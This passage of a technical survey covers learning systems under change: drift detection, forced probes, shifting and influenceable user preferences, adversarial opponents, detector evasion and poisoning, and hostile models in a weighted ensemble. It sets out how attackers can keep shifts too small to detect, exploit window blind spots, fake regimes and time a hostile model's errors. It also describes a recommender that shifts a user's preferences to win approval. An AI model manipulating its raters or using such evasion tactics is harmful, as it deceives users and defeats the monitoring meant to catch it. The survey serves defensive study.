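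A designer who fixes the interval length in advance can do better. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that choose d numbers from a continuous range and observe one loss per round. When the losses curve upwards in every direction, the paper's algorithm has regret of order d√B on all intervals of up to B rounds. With d = 1 and B = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 100. It gives no useful guarantee on intervals shorter than 100 rounds, and it allows an average regret of about 0.01 per round for as long as the system runs.

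### Two observations per round

The lower bound depends on the system having to act on B to observe its loss. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates acting from observing. In each round, the system picks one model to act on and one to observe, without knowing either loss in advance. It learns the second model's loss but does not incur it. The paper proves that this is enough for low regret on intervals of every length at once. Earlier methods that achieved this needed more observations per round for longer runs.

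The algorithm runs several copies of EXP3, which restart after blocks of different lengths, and weights the copies by their results. Each round has three steps:

1. It picks a copy according to the weights and acts on the model which that copy chooses.
2. It picks a second model to observe. Half of the probability follows the average of all the copies' preferences, and the other half favors models to which at least one copy gives a high probability.
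3. It divides the observed loss by the probability of having observed that model, and uses the result to update every copy and the weights of the copies.

Copies on short blocks often restart with equal weights, so the system keeps observing models it has stopped acting on. It could instead pick the second model completely at random, but the regret would be about √N times as large.

Lu and colleagues ran a simulation with 30 options and 4,096 rounds in which the best option changed every 1,024 rounds. Ordinary EXP3 performed well until the first change and then declined quickly, while the new algorithm recovered after each change. When the changes came at irregular times, a version with a single block length of 1,024 performed poorly. They averaged only five runs, which is enough to illustrate the theory but too few to measure the advantage precisely.

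The guarantee for an interval of length τ is of order √(Nτ ln N) × (ln T)^1.5. With N = 10 models and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this exceeds τ for every interval shorter than about 61,000 rounds, even ignoring constant factors. The proof shows what is possible in principle, but it guarantees little about a change that lasts a few thousand rounds.

A system cannot always score a second model. A forecasting system can run another model in the background and score it when the outcome arrives. If models take a lot of compute to run, scoring two instead of all of them saves a great deal of it. A recommender system, however, cannot learn how a user would have reacted to an item it never showed.

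### Adding forced probes to a detector

Where acting is the only way to observe, a system can set aside some rounds for checking. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, combine three parts:

- A learner designed for an environment that never changes. One example is UCB, which picks the model with the highest plausible reward, given how often it has tried each one.
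- Forced probes, in which the system uses every model once, at regular intervals, whatever the learner prefers.
- A detector for each model. If any of them raises an alarm, the system discards all its data on every model and restarts the learner.

In theory, the detector needs the probes because a good learner soon stops trying inferior models. Over T rounds, the learner uses each of them only about log T times. The detector needs about that many observations after a change, so without probes, collecting them could take most of the run.

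If the system spends a share α of its T rounds on probes, it loses at most about αT. With N models, the system then takes about (N log T)/α rounds to detect a change, and this delay recurs in each of the m stretches. The two losses are equal when α is √(mN log T/T), or 7.6% for 5 models, 10 stretches and 100,000 rounds. Since the system does not know m, it starts with a low rate and raises it after each restart.

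The resulting regret, relative to the best model in each round, is of order √(mNT log T). Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √(mNT) in general, so little improvement is possible. But the guarantee holds only if changes are large enough to detect and at least about √(T log T) rounds apart, which is around 1,100 rounds in this example.

Their simulations used 5 models and 100,000 rounds, and did not enforce the required spacing. The table shows the average regret over 2,000 runs. KlUCB is a refinement of UCB that tries inferior models less often.

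| | About 10 changes | About 3,160 changes |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, no detector | 7,563 | 17,044 |
| klUCB, no detector | 8,541 | 19,556 |
| klUCB with detector and probes | 972 | 13,247 |
| Changes detected | 7.7 | 176 |

When changes were rare, the detector cut klUCB's regret by almost 90%. When changes came every 32 rounds on average, the detector caught fewer than 6% of them but still helped. Without a detector, UCB did better than klUCB because it kept trying inferior models, which is wasteful in a stable environment but useful in a changing one.

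The evidence for the probes is weaker. Huang and colleagues used only a twentieth of the rate in the formula above, so before the first alarm the learner probed each model about once every 4,200 rounds. Yet the average delay for the changes it detected was about 25 rounds, so most alarms must have come from models it was already using. In a direct test over ten million rounds, average regret was 20,729 with probes and 22,260 without. This difference could easily be chance, because there were only 20 runs of each and results varied widely between runs. Probes should matter most when the performance of the model in use stays the same and another model improves, as in the example with A and B.

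#### Choosing what to probe

Probing every action would take too long when there are many. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to nine kinds of bandit problem and uses their structure to reduce the number of probes. If a system picks 3 of 12 items at a time and sees the result for each, four probes cover all of them. If rewards depend linearly on d features, probing d suitably different actions is enough, however many exist.

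Their method, DAL, had the lowest regret in their simulations with abrupt changes. It also did well under slow drift, even though the theory assumes abrupt changes. A competing method that gives old data less weight had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one test at the slowest drift, but did better than DAL in two of three settings with fast drift. It also received the true amount of drift, which a real system would not have.

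Gerogiannis and colleagues then let the system choose its probes. It favored those that had already shown signs of a change, while still trying each one regularly, instead of going through them in a fixed order. This made almost no difference to regret over 50,000 rounds but cut it by 13% over a million. In a separate test over a million rounds, the average detection delay fell from 7,482 rounds to 3,288. The detectors in that test used only the probes, which helps to explain why the delays were so much longer than 25 rounds.

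#### When actions change what comes next

Probing is harder when each action affects the next situation, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards over a series of actions. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) describes a system that occasionally takes random actions for a whole episode and uses the data only to test whether the rewards or the chances of moving from one situation to another have changed. If the test signals a change, the system restarts its learner at the end of the episode.

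With 10 situations, 4 actions and 5 steps per episode, the system monitors 200 reward records and 2,000 records of what happened next. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method matches a lower bound on regret that the same paper proves. It also collected the most reward on all ten simulated benchmarks with abrupt changes. The paper identifies an error in the proof of seemingly comparable guarantees for an earlier method, MASTER. By the paper's calculation, MASTER's test would need at least 10^19 episodes to raise an alarm on these benchmarks.

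DARLING's guarantee assumes that random actions reach every situation reasonably often. Suppose one situation can be reached only by choosing the correct action out of two, ten times in a row. Random actions reach it in one probing episode out of 1,024. If 1% of episodes are probes, the system visits it about once in 100,000 episodes, so a change there could go unnoticed for a very long time.

Random actions are also unacceptable if one could do irreversible harm. The system would then have to ask a mentor or test the actions in a simulator, which may itself be out of date.

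### Checking a model of value

When a model estimates how good an outcome is, the system can check the estimate only against ratings, rewards or corrections from people. This feedback depends on what happened, what the person wants, and how the system collects and records the response, and any of these can change.

Suppose an assistant orders dinner for a user, who rates each meal from 1 to 5. The assistant has models that predict what each restaurant will deliver, and two value models. One value model favors steak and has 99% of the weight, and the other favors vegetables. After months of giving the same steakhouse 5s, the user gives ten 1s in a row.

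Exponential weights with η = 0.5 would count each bad rating as a loss of 1 for the steak model and 0 for the vegetable model. Ten such ratings would raise the vegetable model's weight from 1% to 60%. But the ratings could have at least three causes. The steakhouse may have hired a worse cook, the user may have become a vegetarian, or an update may have reversed the scale so that 1 now means excellent. Of these, only the change in the user's diet would justify shifting weight to the vegetable model.

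Two checks would tell these cases apart:

| Cause | Rating for a good steak from another restaurant | Answer when asked about the steakhouse dinner | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse cook | High | "I disliked it" | Update the restaurant predictions and keep the value models |
| User became a vegetarian | Low | "I disliked it" | Reweight the value models and keep the restaurant predictions |
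| Reversed scale | Low | "I liked it" | Correct the recent ratings and keep all the weights |

Offering a steak from another restaurant is a kind of forced probe, and it risks serving meat to a vegetarian. Asking the person is less risky, but it helps only if the answer does not have the same fault as the rating. The causes can also occur together, so one check may not be enough.

The cause also determines which old data remain useful. Run and Ding point out that after a change in preferences, records of past success can become examples of what not to do, especially for a system trained to imitate its best results. The months of five-star steak dinners would mislead an assistant whose user has become vegetarian. But its records of what each restaurant delivered are still accurate, so it should reinterpret the old ratings instead of deleting all the data.

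### Following preferences that change

If preferences really have changed and the ratings are reliable, the system can often adapt quickly. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that feedback after each action is essential when nothing in the user's request reveals the change. Suppose the right choice between two actions switches once, at a random point in 1,000 rounds. Without feedback, the best plan is to change actions halfway through, which averages about 250 mistakes. With feedback, the system can change actions after its first mistake and make no others.

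That calculation assumes every correction is accurate. If the rating scale has been reversed, a rule that changes course at the first bad rating would immediately abandon the right action.

People can react only to what the system shows them, so learning their preferences also involves partial feedback. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that tailors summaries of product reviews to each user. When a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of the products to another, the system's estimates followed with a delay, and a version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one that did not. If the system had stopped showing an aspect because the user once ignored it, the user would have had little chance to show a new interest in it.

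Experimenting is most useful if the new preferences last. In a test of a method called *PEARL* (2026), the preferences of 75% of users shifted over three periods and then stayed fixed for seven. All methods did much worse during the shift. PEARL experimented during it, and by the tenth period its average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a method that always chose what currently looked best. The test did not include preferences that keep changing, on the grounds that real preferences settle down. If users' preferences had changed again before the tenth period, experimenting would have had less time to improve PEARL's reward.

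### When the system influences its raters

In the cases so far, the user's preferences changed for reasons unrelated to the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose actions can change what people want. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100.

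If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, it should show him conspiracy theories in any run longer than two rounds. Over ten rounds, the ratings add up to 800. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have essentially this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A system that reweights value models by their record would draw the same conclusion. Suppose one value model describes Bob's original preferences and another describes his new ones. With η = 0.5, and a loss of 1 per round for the original model after the change, twenty ratings would multiply the odds in favor of the new model by e^10, or about 22,000. The new model correctly describes what Bob now wants, but its higher weight does not show that the system was right to change him.

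Approval is evidence of a good outcome only if it is more likely after a good outcome than after a bad one. If Bob would approve of 90% of good recommendations and 30% of bad ones, his approval triples the odds that a recommendation was good. If the system influences him until he approves of 95% of both, his approval leaves the odds unchanged. A system that still treats his approval as evidence will give more weight to the value models that recommend influencing people, because their recommendations produce the most approval.

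Disapproval can mislead in the same way. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to become a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. His later complaints would not prove that the assistant was wrong to help him.

Using only a person's original preferences also has drawbacks. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy material even if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system would have to do nothing in many situations. They also show that influence that seems harmful and influence that seems welcome can have the same mathematical description, so no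 formula based on the ratings alone can distinguish them.

A system can still avoid the worst error if it uses Bob's later ratings only to estimate what he wants now, and not to raise the weight of the value model that recommended changing him. To judge that model, the system needs evidence that its own influence did not produce, such as what Bob said beforehand about the changes he would welcome. Comparing him with similar users who never saw the material can show whether the system caused the change, but not whether the change was good for him.

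## Whether someone engineered the change

Bob's preferences changed as a side effect of what the system showed him. An opponent may instead change the environment, or the data that describe it, to mislead the system. Many of the guarantees described earlier still hold in that case, but they cover less than they seem to.

### What regret bounds leave out

The bound for exponential weights holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses round by round after studying all the system's past weights. It holds without further conditions if the system averages its models' predictions. If the system instead picks one model at random, the bound holds on average, as long as the opponent cannot know the next pick in advance.

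But regret compares the system with its models on the losses that actually occurred, and ignores how the opponent would have reacted if the system had acted differently. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that regret can therefore miss large losses the system could have avoided. Suppose a system picks model A or B with equal probability in the first of 1,000 rounds, and neither model has any loss in that round. If the system picks A, the opponent makes both models fail in every later round. If it picks B, neither model ever fails.

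A system that picks A loses 999. Each model also loses 999 over the same rounds, so regret is zero. Tracking regret is also zero, because no sequence of models would have done better on those losses. But a system that used B from the start would have lost nothing.

Arora and colleagues therefore use *policy regret*:

policy regret = (system's total loss) − (smallest total loss from using one model throughout, given how the opponent would have reacted)

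In the example, policy regret is 999 if the system starts with A and zero if it starts with B, or 499.5 on average. No rule can prevent this, because the system has no evidence before the first round and an opponent who knows the rule can attach the penalty to whichever model the system is most likely to pick first. With N models, expected policy regret is then at least about T/N.

Ordinary regret can even make bad choices look good. If the opponent makes every model fail in the round after each use of A, a system that always uses A has almost no regret, because the other models do just as badly. For irreversible actions, Plaut and colleagues avoided the same problem by comparing the system with a separate run by the mentor.

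### Opponents with short memories

A system can achieve low policy regret if the opponent reacts only to the system's last few choices. Arora and colleagues propose using each chosen model for a batch of rounds before choosing again. If the opponent remembers m choices, only the first m rounds of a batch can reflect the previous model. The rest show how the opponent treats the current model when the system uses it consistently.

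Longer batches give cleaner evidence but fewer chances to learn. With 10 models, a million rounds, partial feedback and an opponent who remembers one choice, the best batch length is about 29 rounds. The bound on policy regret is then about 103,000, or 0.1 per round.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, worked out how fast policy regret has to grow against different opponents. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the best possible rates are:

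| Opponent | Full feedback | Partial feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the losses in advance | √T | √T |
| Also charges the system for each change of model | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Reacts to a limited number of past choices (two or more) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Reacts to the whole history | T | T |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The second row matters even without a hostile opponent, since changing models often takes time or money. In the proof, the losses of two models rise and fall together, but one model's loss is always slightly lower, by 0.01 per round in a run of a million rounds. The difference is obvious under full feedback. Under partial feedback, a system that stays with one model learns only about the shared movement, so it has to switch about 10,000 times to find out which model is better. If each switch adds 1 to the system's loss, switching adds about 10,000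 in total. If the system switches much less often, it cannot tell the models apart, and the gap of 0.01 per round adds up to a similar amount.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settled the rate for losses between 0 and 1, up to constants. Gan's algorithm improves on using one model for each whole batch by switching at random times within the batch. It gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch, when the shared movement has had little time to obscure the difference between the models. For two models and a million rounds, this reduces the rate by a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constants.

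Full feedback stops helping in the third row because the opponent can base each round's loss on the system's earlier choices and give both models that same loss. Observing the second model's loss then adds no information.

An opponent can also react to the system's probes. In *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026), a neglected model sometimes improves, but the opponent reverses the improvement as soon as the system tries that model. Frequent probes therefore add losses and gain almost nothing, while a system that never probes misses the improvement. With 16 switches in 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, a system that keeps its ordinary regret near 100 can have a tracking regret of 1,600, whereas a system that balances the two has about 400 of each.

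### Exploiting a slow response

An opponent can also exploit a learner's long memory. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies games against learners that choose whichever action has the best average record, as exponential weights tends to do. The opponent plays one way for half the game, until the learner has settled on the matching response, and then changes. In the paper's example, an opponent committed to a fixed strategy could earn at most zero per round, but one who changes halfway averages about 1 per round, while the learner's regret stays low throughout.

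Learners with low *swap regret* prevent this. Swap regret compares the system with versions of itself that replace every use of one model with another, such as using B whenever it used A. As *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains, an opponent facing such a learner can earn no more than it would by playing a fixed strategy, apart from a per-round amount that shrinks towards zero.

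### Changes too small to detect in time

An opponent can target the drift detector as well as the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) points out that most detectors treat drift as unrelated to the deployed model. But an attacker first probes a classifier, then changes the data to get past it, so the classifier partly determines which changes will happen. The paper argues that making evasion slightly easier can be worthwhile if it keeps attacks detectable, because retraining cannot separate malicious data from legitimate data when the imitation is perfect.

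Even when CUSUM knows exactly what to look for, halving a shift quadruples the time it needs to detect it, by the earlier formula. An opponent, unlike a natural cause, can choose the size of the shift with the detector in mind. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyses an opponent who knows the detector's false-alarm rate. It measures damage as the size of the shift times the average delay before the alarm.

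Suppose the noise is 1 and the detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 rounds. The formulas give an average delay of 15 rounds for a shift of 1, so the damage is 15. For a shift of 0.03, the delay is about 2,600 rounds and the damage is 77. Much smaller shifts take even longer to detect, but they do so little harm per round that the total damage falls.

A better test would not help, because the calculation already assumes the optimal test and a known shift size. The false-alarm rate does matter, because the largest possible damage grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore raises that limit tenfold. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the analysis to data that arrive one observation at a time.

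### Blind spots

Some detectors miss even large changes. Many compare the data in two windows. Suppose each window covers 100 rounds, and the environment alternates between favoring model A for 50 rounds and model B for 50. Every window then contains 50 rounds of each kind, wherever it starts, so the two windows always look alike.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, a detector that compares two adjacent sliding windows misses exactly those changes that repeat every window length. If the first window stays fixed at the start of the run, the detector misses repeating patterns whose average matches that window. If the first window grows to include all earlier data, it misses only certain changes that finish before the comparisons begin.

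They tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 observations, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. On a repeating pattern, the lowest p-value that the sliding windows found anywhere in the stream was above 0.27 in 90% of runs. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed.) With the growing window, the lowest p-value was close to zero. The results matched the theory in 24 of the 25 combinations.

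A detector's blind spot can also be useful. Pressure in a water network follows daily and weekly cycles. A detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows reacted mainly to a leak.

### Faked changes

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe the opposite threat, in which false data make a system adapt when nothing has changed, or disrupt its adaptation to a real change. They distinguish two kinds of attack. Scattered false examples, such as records with the wrong label, rarely trigger an alarm but slow learning after a real change. A coherent set of false examples can pass for a new regime and may trigger an alarm, after which the system replaces its model with one trained on the false data.

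Their experiments compared a new detector with five standard ones on six artificial and six real data streams, each containing one to ten million examples. All the detectors guided the same type of classifier. One set of tests randomly changed the labels of 5% to 25% of examples, and the other inserted 10 to 100 false regimes of 250 examples each.

With the standard detectors, accuracy often approached random guessing as the share of wrong labels rose. The false regimes did more harm, and enough of them pushed accuracy below random guessing. Since 100 false regimes contain only 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of any stream, the coherence of the false examples seems to matter more than their number.

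The new detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and looks for changes in its reconstruction error. It limits the influence of extreme examples and ignores inputs that look corrupted. Accuracy fell much less with this detector and showed no sharp drop even when 25% of the labels were wrong. But the attacks were random label changes and regimes from standard data generators, and none was designed to defeat this detector. The accuracy curves are stronger evidence than the paper's summary score, which is hard to interpret because the formula defines it as a loss while the analysis treats higher values as better.

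False data can hide real changes and create false ones at the same time. In *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, Li and Yu (2021) applied an existing robust method to almost four years of daily air-pollution readings from Beijing, and it found two change points. After they altered some readings, the method missed both and reported one false change point. Their own method, which compares averages that resist outliers, found the same two change points in both versions. They also prove that a small enough share of false data barely affects how hard changes are to detect. With 1,000 observations and at least 200 in each regime, that share is about 3.5%, ignoring constants.

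An alarm is also a poor sign of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested attacks on a system that monitors networks of connected devices. None of the detector's alarms coincided with examples whose labels the researchers had flipped, and few coincided with examples they had added noise to.

### How the five answers compare

| | If an opponent hides a change | If an opponent fakes a change |
|---|---|---|
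| Follow recent success | Weights still respond to losses, but noise can mask a small gap | Weights soon move to the wrong model |
| Detect and restart | The old record stays in force | One alarm can erase a good record |
| Bring back old models | An old model returns only if losses or an alarm favor it | The right model can return quickly, but the fake regime may enter the store |
| Keep weights nearly equal | Weights stay as they were | Weights barely move |
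| Act on agreement or ask | The system acts wrongly if the models still agree | False disagreement leads to needless questions |

A restart rule is the most vulnerable to an attack on its detector, since missed alarms make it forget too slowly and false alarms make it forget too quickly. On the pattern that alternates every 50 rounds, which evades the alarm, exponential weights that restart only after an alarm lose about 50 in every 100 rounds, the same as equal weights. Fixed share, with the earlier settings of η = 0.5 and α = 0.01, loses about 18 because it doesn't rely on an alarm.

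The same speed makes fixed share easy to mislead. In the two-model example, eight rounds of false results are enough to give the wrong model most of the weight. Equal weights resist this best but respond slowest when a change is real. Asking a mentor protects the system only if the mentor has time to answer. Korycki and Krawczyk similarly warn that when a system pays experts to label unusual examples, false ones can use up the budget even if the experts recognize them.

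### Defences

#### Varied and randomised tests

An opponent who knows the window length can fit a pattern to it. Choosing the length at random or running several detectors at once makes this harder. Hinder and colleagues show that a combination of detectors misses only the changes that all of them miss. They also report that tests that look for any change within a single window do not have this blind spot.

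Differences between a drift detector and the model it protects can also make attacks harder. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks that had to get past both a malware classifier and a drift detector. Larger manipulations usually worked better against the classifier alone, but some made the file look so unusual that the detector flagged it. Adding more poisoned samples could also backfire. Many attacks still succeeded despite these obstacles.

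None of this prevents very small shifts, which the optimal test also detects slowly. Random timing also doesn't stop an opponent who waits for a probe and then reverses the change.

#### Independent sources of data

If an opponent supplies false data that match what a real change would produce, no test on those data alone can show that they are false. The system also needs data from a source the opponent does not control.

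*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) studies a network of sensors in which an opponent controls one. A simple attack makes CUSUM's detection delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to the logarithm of that time. With one false alarm per 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the delay would be 10,000 rounds instead of 9. Waiting until a second sensor raises an alarm restores the logarithmic delay, because at least one of the two alarms must come from a sensor the opponent doesn't control. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) extends this to any number of corrupted sensors with a known maximum.

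The designer has to know that maximum, and the sensors have to be independent, because ten models reading the same poisoned feed count as one source.

#### Limits on how fast weights move

Limiting how much weight can move per round gives the system time to check a change before relying on it. Suppose fixed share in the two-model example can move at most 0.02 of the weight per round. Eight rounds of false results then raise the wrong model's weight to about 0.17, instead of 0.52. But after a real change, the system loses about 25 before it adapts, instead of 8.5. A limit is therefore most useful where acting on a false change would do much more harm than responding late to a real one. It doesn't stop an opponent who can keep producing false results until enough weight has moved.

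#### Keeping the old model after a restart

With many detectors, an alarm causes the system to replace its old model. The system could instead keep a frozen copy, which learns nothing from the suspect data, and use fixed share to divide weight between the copy and the new model. With the earlier settings, the copy can regain most of the weight in about eight rounds if the alarm was false and the false data stop. Under partial feedback, the system also has to try the copy occasionally.

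An opponent who can imitate the old regime could also get the system to restore the frozen copy. Restoring it cannot undo anything the system did while it relied on the new model, so the system should delay irreversible actions until an independent source confirms the change.

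## Whether one of the models is hostile

An independent source of outcomes protects a system when an attacker has altered its data, but it does not help when the outcomes are genuine and the attacker controls one of the system's models. The attacker can make that model predict correctly until the system has given it more weight, then make it predict falsely when the system relies on it most.

A hostile model can do more harm than an incompetent one. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated a learner that studied an expert's choices before acting. The learner at worst gained nothing from an expert that mostly chose at random, but it did worse than with no data when the expert's choices were mostly adversarial, because those choices misled it about the world.

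### Two models, one of them honest

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that predicts yes-or-no outcomes with two models. One model is honest and is right with probability μ in each round, independently of the past. An attacker controls the other model, knows every outcome in advance, and wants to maximize the system's total loss.

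The system uses exponential weights. After each error it multiplies the model's weight by a penalty factor, here 0.5, and rescales. Its loss is the weight it has on false predictions. If the hostile model's weight is p, there are four cases:

| Honest model | Hostile model | System's loss | Odds in favor of the hostile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | p | Halve |
| Wrong | Right | 1 − p | Double |
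| Right | Right | 0 | Stay the same |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Stay the same |

If the attacker must fix the whole plan in advance, the long-run loss per round is at most 1 − μ, which is what the honest model would lose on its own. With μ = 0.8, that is 0.20. Making a false prediction in every round is close to the attacker's best fixed plan. The hostile model's weight starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, one step each time the honest model is right. The false predictions therefore add 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, or about 1.26, to the system's total loss, however long the run.

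The weighting rule seems more robust than Etesami and colleagues conclude. They judge it not very robust because a naive attacker can do almost as much damage as a clever one, but an attacker with a fixed plan adds almost nothing per round to the honest model's own losses.

The more serious problem is that an attacker can choose when the system's losses occur. Suppose the hostile model is right for 100 rounds and then wrong for 25. The honest model makes about 20 errors in the first 100 rounds, which raises the odds in favor of the hostile model to about a million to one. The system loses about 24 in the next 25 rounds. Its total loss is about 25.5, compared with 25 for the honest model alone, so its regret is tiny. But the attacker has moved nearly all the losses into 25 rounds of their choosing, which could include the most important decision of the run.

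### An attacker who reacts

An attacker who can see the current weights before each prediction can also raise the average loss. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that the worst long-run loss under such an attack is above 1 − μ and at most 1 − μ², which is 0.36 when μ = 0.8.

Their lower bound comes from a simple alternating strategy:

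1. While the hostile model's weight is 1/2, it predicts falsely. As soon as the honest model is right, the hostile model's weight drops to 1/3.
2. While its weight is 1/3, it predicts correctly. As soon as the honest model is wrong, its weight returns to 1/2.

The drop adds 1/2 to the system's loss. The return reduces it by 1/3, because a correct prediction with a weight of 1/3 offsets part of the honest model's error. The attacker therefore adds a net 1/6 per cycle. On average the drop takes 1.25 rounds and the return takes 5, so the attacker adds 1/6 ÷ 6.25, or about 0.027, per round. This brings the system's loss to about 0.227 per round.

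With these settings, no other strategy does better in the long run. Any lasting gain comes from moving down and back up between neighboring weights, and each cycle gains the difference between the two weights. Starting from 1/2, the possible weights are …, 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, …, and the largest gap is 1/6. The limit of 0.36 is higher because it covers every penalty factor.

By the same reasoning, harsher penalties make this attack more damaging. With a penalty factor of 0.1, one error cuts the hostile model's weight from 1/2 to 1/11, but one error by the honest model restores it to 1/2. The gap between these two weights is 0.41, and the system's loss is 0.265 per round. With a mild factor of 0.9, the loss is 0.204 per round.

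In Etesami and colleagues' simulations, the reacting attacker's advantage over fixed plans also grew with the length of the run. They found the best reacting strategy by working backwards from the last round, which is fast because the weight can take only a limited number of values. But the attacker needs to know the outcomes. If it has no information about them, its best strategy is to toss a coin in each round.

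### Reducing the learning rate over time

Milder penalties leave smaller gaps, so the system can remove the attacker's gain by lowering the learning rate during the run. Bayraktar and colleagues use a rate of √(8 ln 2/t) in round t and show that the long-run loss returns to 1 − μ. Under their bound, the system loses at most 118 more than the honest model over 10,000 rounds. With a constant penalty factor of 0.5, the alternating attack adds about 267.

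The proof relies on the ordinary regret bound. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) points out that this bound holds for any set of models, including models that adapt during the run. With a constant learning rate, the bound contains the term ηT/8, which grows in proportion to T, so the bound does not rule out the attack.

How much damage a hostile model can do depends on how the system applies the falling rate. In the theorem behind the proof, from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook, the system recalculates every weight from the models' total losses, using the latest rate. But Bayraktar and colleagues' printed formula multiplies each loss by the rate at the time, so early results count for more than later ones. A hostile model can exploit this with a fixed plan. After 10,000 correct predictions, it can make about 5,600 false ones before its weight falls to one half, and the system's average loss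 over the whole run is about 0.36 per round. If the system recalculates the weights from total losses, the hostile model can make only about 2,500 false predictions before its weight falls that far, and the average loss is 0.20.

Even the correct version assumes that the honest model keeps performing well. After a regime change, it adjusts its weights as slowly as any other form of exponential weights.

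### How fixed share pardons a hostile model

Fixed share solves that problem by returning some weight to every model after each round. With two models and α = 0.01, the hostile model's weight never falls below 0.005. If it starts from that minimum and both models are right in every round, its weight after n rounds is

0.5 − 0.495 × 0.99^n

This reaches 0.25 after about 68 rounds. After the first ten or so false predictions, further ones hardly delay the recovery. If the penalty factor is 0.5 and the honest model was right each time, the hostile model needs about 67 rounds to recover, whether it made ten false predictions in a row or 10,000. Under exponential weights, 50 false predictions that the honest model did not share would cut the hostile model's weight to about 10^−15, and rounds in which both models are right would leave it there.

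The hostile model regains weight faster if the honest model makes mistakes. Suppose the honest model is wrong every fifth round and the hostile one is always right. After 15 rounds, a system that picks one model at random by weight has at least a one in four chance of acting on the hostile model's next prediction.

The attacker can also cause steady losses. If the honest model is always right and the hostile one always wrong, fixed share loses about 10 per 1,000 rounds for as long as the run lasts, while exponential weights loses 1.26 in total.

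Fixed share can't let honest models regain weight without letting hostile ones do the same. A model that suits the new regime but not the old one has a record of errors followed by correct predictions, and so does a hostile model that an attacker is preparing for another attack. No rule based on prediction scores alone can distinguish the two.

Lowering α helps, however, because it delays the hostile model much more than an honest one. With a penalty factor of 0.5, and with each model starting from the minimum weight, the figures are:

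| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model overtakes the old one after a regime change | 7 rounds | 10 rounds |
| Hostile model reaches 0.25 if both models are always right | 68 rounds | 692 rounds |
| Hostile model reaches 0.25 if the honest one errs every fifth round | 15 rounds | 35 rounds |

An honest model recovers quickly because the odds in its favor double every round while the old model is failing. A hostile model gains weight only through the sharing step, unless the honest model makes errors. When the honest model is very accurate, lowering α therefore limits the hostile model without slowing the honest model's recovery much. This defense is weaker if the honest model is less accurate.

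The other answers also have weaknesses against a hostile model. A restart immediately restores its weight to 1/2, even after it has been caught. Bringing back old models favors a hostile model that once had a good record. Equal weighting never reduces its influence, so if it is always wrong and μ = 0.8, the system loses 0.6 per round. Acting only where all credible models agree prevents the hostile model from forcing an action that the honest model rules out, but the hostile model can still block actions and cause needless questions.

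### Trust that falls fast and rises slowly

Designers of online marketplaces and file-sharing networks face the same problem with dishonest members, and many use reputation systems to decide whom to trust. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, propose a score with three parts: the latest rating, the average of past ratings, and the difference between the two. The difference counts for more when it is negative. In one experiment, the formula was

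trust = 0.2 × latest + 0.8 × history + g × (latest − history)

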